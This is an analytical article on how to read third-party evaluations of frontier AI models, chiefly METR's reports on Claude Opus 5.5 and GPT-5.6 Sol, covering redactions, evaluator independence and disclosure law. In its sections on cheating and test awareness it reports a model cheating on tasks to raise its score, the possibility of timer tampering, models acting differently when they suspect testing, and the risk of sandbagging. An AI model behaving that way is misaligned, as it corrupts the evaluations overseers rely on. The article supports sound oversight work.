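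An evaluator may be right to be confident in a conclusion, but readers have less reason to be if the developer removed evidence that supports it. Readers of the acceleration assessment have to rely mostly on METR's judgement. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

Reviewers may also have read a different version of a report from the public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the second version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, drew on five passages that are missing from the public report. METR had also seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

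### How working relationships affect the reports

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that its relationships with companies influenced its work. It says it relies on good relationships with them, and that this was one reason it let companies leave silently. It also objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

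METR stands by its conclusions. Most evaluators would drop a claim they couldn't defend, whoever it was about. The decision to avoid comparisons is worse for readers, because a company with poor safeguards is under less pressure to improve if nobody can tell that its competitors do better.

Some of the ties between evaluators and developers are personal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules. Auditors follow such rules because outsiders usually can't tell whether a friendship changed a finding. The ties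 Gyges describes don't show that any of METR's findings were changed.

### Can voluntary access hold a company to account?

Gyges argues that it can't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, and their agency can penalise it. Gyges finds the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

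*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a related complaint, that evaluators act as subordinates who depend on companies for access and end up helping with their public relations. One reply is that any law constraining AI companies will need a means of enforcement, and lawmakers will find it easier to write such a law if working evaluation methods already exist.

Voluntary access has also produced evidence that outsiders would otherwise lack. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested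 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

METR doesn't claim to hold companies to account, and says that neither the Sol evaluation nor the *Frontier Risk Report* could do so reliably. So both sides can agree that these reports provide evidence but don't enforce anything. They disagree about whether voluntary reports help bring about regulation or make it seem unnecessary, and the reports can't settle that.

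Evaluators also rely on companies for most of their facts. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts in a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. This is efficient because the company already has the records, but evaluators need some assurance that its answers are true and complete. For example, Anthropic's first answer about pressure on its models' chain of thought turned out to be doubtful, and the problem came to light only because METR asked for details.

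One contributor to *Total research transparency would be nice*, who had just spent months on such an assessment, would prefer companies' safety research to be public by default. Evaluators would then no longer have to negotiate over each fact they want to publish, justifying in advance why it is closely connected to misalignment. Developers would object that competitors could use much of this research, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in November.

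Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access is worth little if the findings don't affect a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is easier to hold a company to than a general promise of access, because the evaluator can publish a finding that it is false.

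### What the law requires

Current law does more to make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators than to guarantee those evaluators access. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires them to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

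SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, give it any particular access or publish its report. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so.

SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules apply to the developer's own documents, not to an evaluator's report. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

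The EU's AI Act goes further on evaluation, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them with fines. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to Meta.

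The code commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but they must justify the decision to the European AI Office. If an outside evaluator did take part, the signatories send the office any available report, subject to confidentiality.

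The code is less specific about what those evaluators should see. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations. Apollo wants official guidelines to set a similar standard for outside evaluators, giving them the same access as internal teams unless the company can show that they don't need it.

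Most of this disclosure goes to the regulator. The public gets a summary of the developer's report only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information. European officials may therefore read outside evaluations that the public never sees.

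## How would a careful reader go through one report?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation the same day. METR took the text from Anthropic's system card, so the two copies count as one source. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions METR in one sentence.

The questions below apply to any evaluation. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol is better for practising the questions about intervals and cheating, because its main figure depends on both.

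### Which model and set-up did METR test?

METR tested Opus 5.5 through an API over ten business days. A developer may still be changing a model before release, so a careful reader checks whether the evaluator reports having the final checkpoint. METR says it had Sol's final checkpoint, but doesn't say whether that or the "railfree" version produced the 11.3-hour horizon. This could matter because some of METR's tasks involve hacking, and a model with its safeguards on might refuse them and fail.

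A careful reader of the Opus 5.5 system card also checks which version of the model was tested for each result, and with which safeguards. When Anthropic ran the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic used a helpful-only version to test covert influence campaigns. Neither result describes the product that customers use, but both help show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

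The amount of reasoning is part of the set-up too. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, points out that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 at maximum effort for the launch page, while customers get medium effort by default. The page doesn't give the effort setting for the older model, Claude Opus 5. On one benchmark of scientific work, the score rose from 29.0% for Opus 5 to 58.7% for Opus 5.5. Maier has no evidence that Anthropic ran Opus 5 at a lower setting, but if it did, part of that gap comes from the setting.

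### What did METR measure, and on how many tasks?

METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, compared with 228 in its time-horizon suite. One of the five, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another uses the set of rated conceptual arguments. Training time shows how well a model did in the speedrun, but scoring the arguments task depends on people's judgement. Models have generally done much better on work that can be measured objectively, so readers should look at the results task by task. They should also check how METR dealt with earlier contest entries, because the code is public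 and a model could have learned it in training.

Tests of one model can't answer the second question, which is about a company over several months. Answering it requires the company's own records, which METR examined for its November assessment.

### How wide is the interval, and how did METR score cheating?

Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Much of that interval lies above 16 hours, where METR considers its task suite unreliable.

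The interval also depends on counting cheating as failure. Both of METR's other scoring rules gave horizons above 40 hours, so the choice of rule changes the estimate by more than the uncertainty the interval covers.

METR doesn't report how many of Sol's runs involved cheating, so readers can't tell whether the three figures differ because of a handful of runs or dozens. Its older report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did give that count, which was 14 runs.

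The Opus 5.5 evaluation had only five tasks, so cheating on one could distort a fifth of the capability testing. In a speedrun, for example, a model might tamper with the timer instead of training faster. Readers need to know whether anyone checked for cheating and, if they found it, what happened to the score. They should also check what any interval covers. If METR ran the speedrun many times, the interval would show how much the model's results vary on that task, but not how well it would do at other AI research.

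### Could the model tell that it was being tested?

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, as well as reasoning about the test environment. METR doesn't report how often this happened or whether Sol behaved differently when it suspected a test.

The main worry about a verdict on capability is sandbagging. METR looked for signs of it in GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, but doesn't mention a similar check for Sol. Sol's cheating is somewhat reassuring, because a model that breaks the rules to raise its score probably isn't trying to look weak on that task, though it could still hold back on others.

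Among Anthropic's claims about Opus 5.5, test awareness matters most for those about alignment. The launch page reports that the model scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 beat recent Claude models on "nearly every measure", so it may not have beaten them on all.

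These scenarios are all simulated, and Anthropic's later readings of the model's internal signals suggest that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 36% of such audits. The score is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 behaves when it believes the situation is real.

### Which claims rest on the developer's word?

METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation opens with a note on independence. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. That approval is a good reason to trust what is in the summary, but a weaker reason to think that nothing unflattering was cut during editing.

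The system card's own verdict on AI research has three parts:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Its AI research abilities are at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Published test results for both models |
| It is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Partly, from public use and outside tests |
| Internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Very little without Anthropic's internal data |

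Anthropic adds that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination". This claim is weak because it would be true both of a thorough test that found no dramatic speed-up and of a test too short to detect one. METR says it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The Sol report also mixes kinds of evidence. METR measured the horizon itself, and could publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. It also used benchmark scores from OpenAI, but doesn't name those benchmarks.

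METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, monitors its internal use of models extensively, and shares incidents with METR. METR saw the shared incidents itself, but testing a model through an API can't confirm how OpenAI trained it or how much internal use the monitoring covers.

### What does the verdict cover, and for how long?

METR calls its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary. The evaluation covers AI research at Anthropic and doesn't assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties. Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment carries over from its August risk report, which predates Opus 5.5.

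Some older METR verdicts came with conditions that show what would overturn them. In August 2025, METR found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or self-replication. Three months later, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" for those threats. Its time horizon was on trend, and METR saw no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could do with its tools and access. A time horizon far above the trend or a risk-critical change would have undermined that verdict. Outsiders can't see a model's architecture or training through an API, so they depend on OpenAI to learn of such changes.

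The Sol verdict has no comparable conditions and no end date. Readers have to work out for themselves that it would fail if, for example, a test without cheating showed Sol to be far ahead of other models.

About six weeks later, METR had much better evidence on its second question for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. In its November assessment, METR estimated that the overall pace had about doubled and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

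These figures don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's September verdict, which was about the speed-up due to AI alone. On METR's figures, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). For AI alone to double the pace, the overall figure would have to be about 2.7, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The November assessment therefore made Anthropic's verdict much less secure but didn't overturn it. Cotra went further and thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

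A reader in December should therefore use the November assessment for the pace of research at Anthropic, but the September tests are still relevant to what Opus 5.5 can do. Future verdicts may rest on weaker measurements. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Two summaries of the Opus 5.5 evaluation

This summary overstates the evaluation:

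> METR independently verified that Claude Opus 5.5 is safe to release. The model does not speed up AI research, stays below Anthropic's risk threshold and is the best-aligned model so far.

This one is accurate:

METR did a preliminary evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so. It had ten business days of API access and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. It did not assess alignment or verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and describes METR's findings as consistent with its conclusions.

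A hurried reader of the launch page might come away with something close to the first summary. Anthropic names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as outside testers there, and in the next sentence reports the model's result on Anthropic's own behavioural audit. Both sentences can be true, but a reader who sees them together may think METR confirmed the audit.

| Overstated words | What the documents support |
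|---|---|
| "independently verified" | A preliminary evaluation, with a summary that Anthropic could edit |
| "safe to release" | Evidence about one risk, the acceleration of AI research |
| "does not speed up AI research" | Anthropic's measures don't show a sustained doubling due to AI |
| "stays below Anthropic's risk threshold" | Anthropic's own conclusion, which METR did not set out to verify |
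| "best-aligned model so far" | The best scores so far on Anthropic's own simulated audit |

Even "AI has not doubled the pace of research" would overstate Anthropic's finding. Anthropic wrote only that its internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling, which could be true even if a doubling had occurred and the measures had missed it. METR's November range leaves that possibility open.
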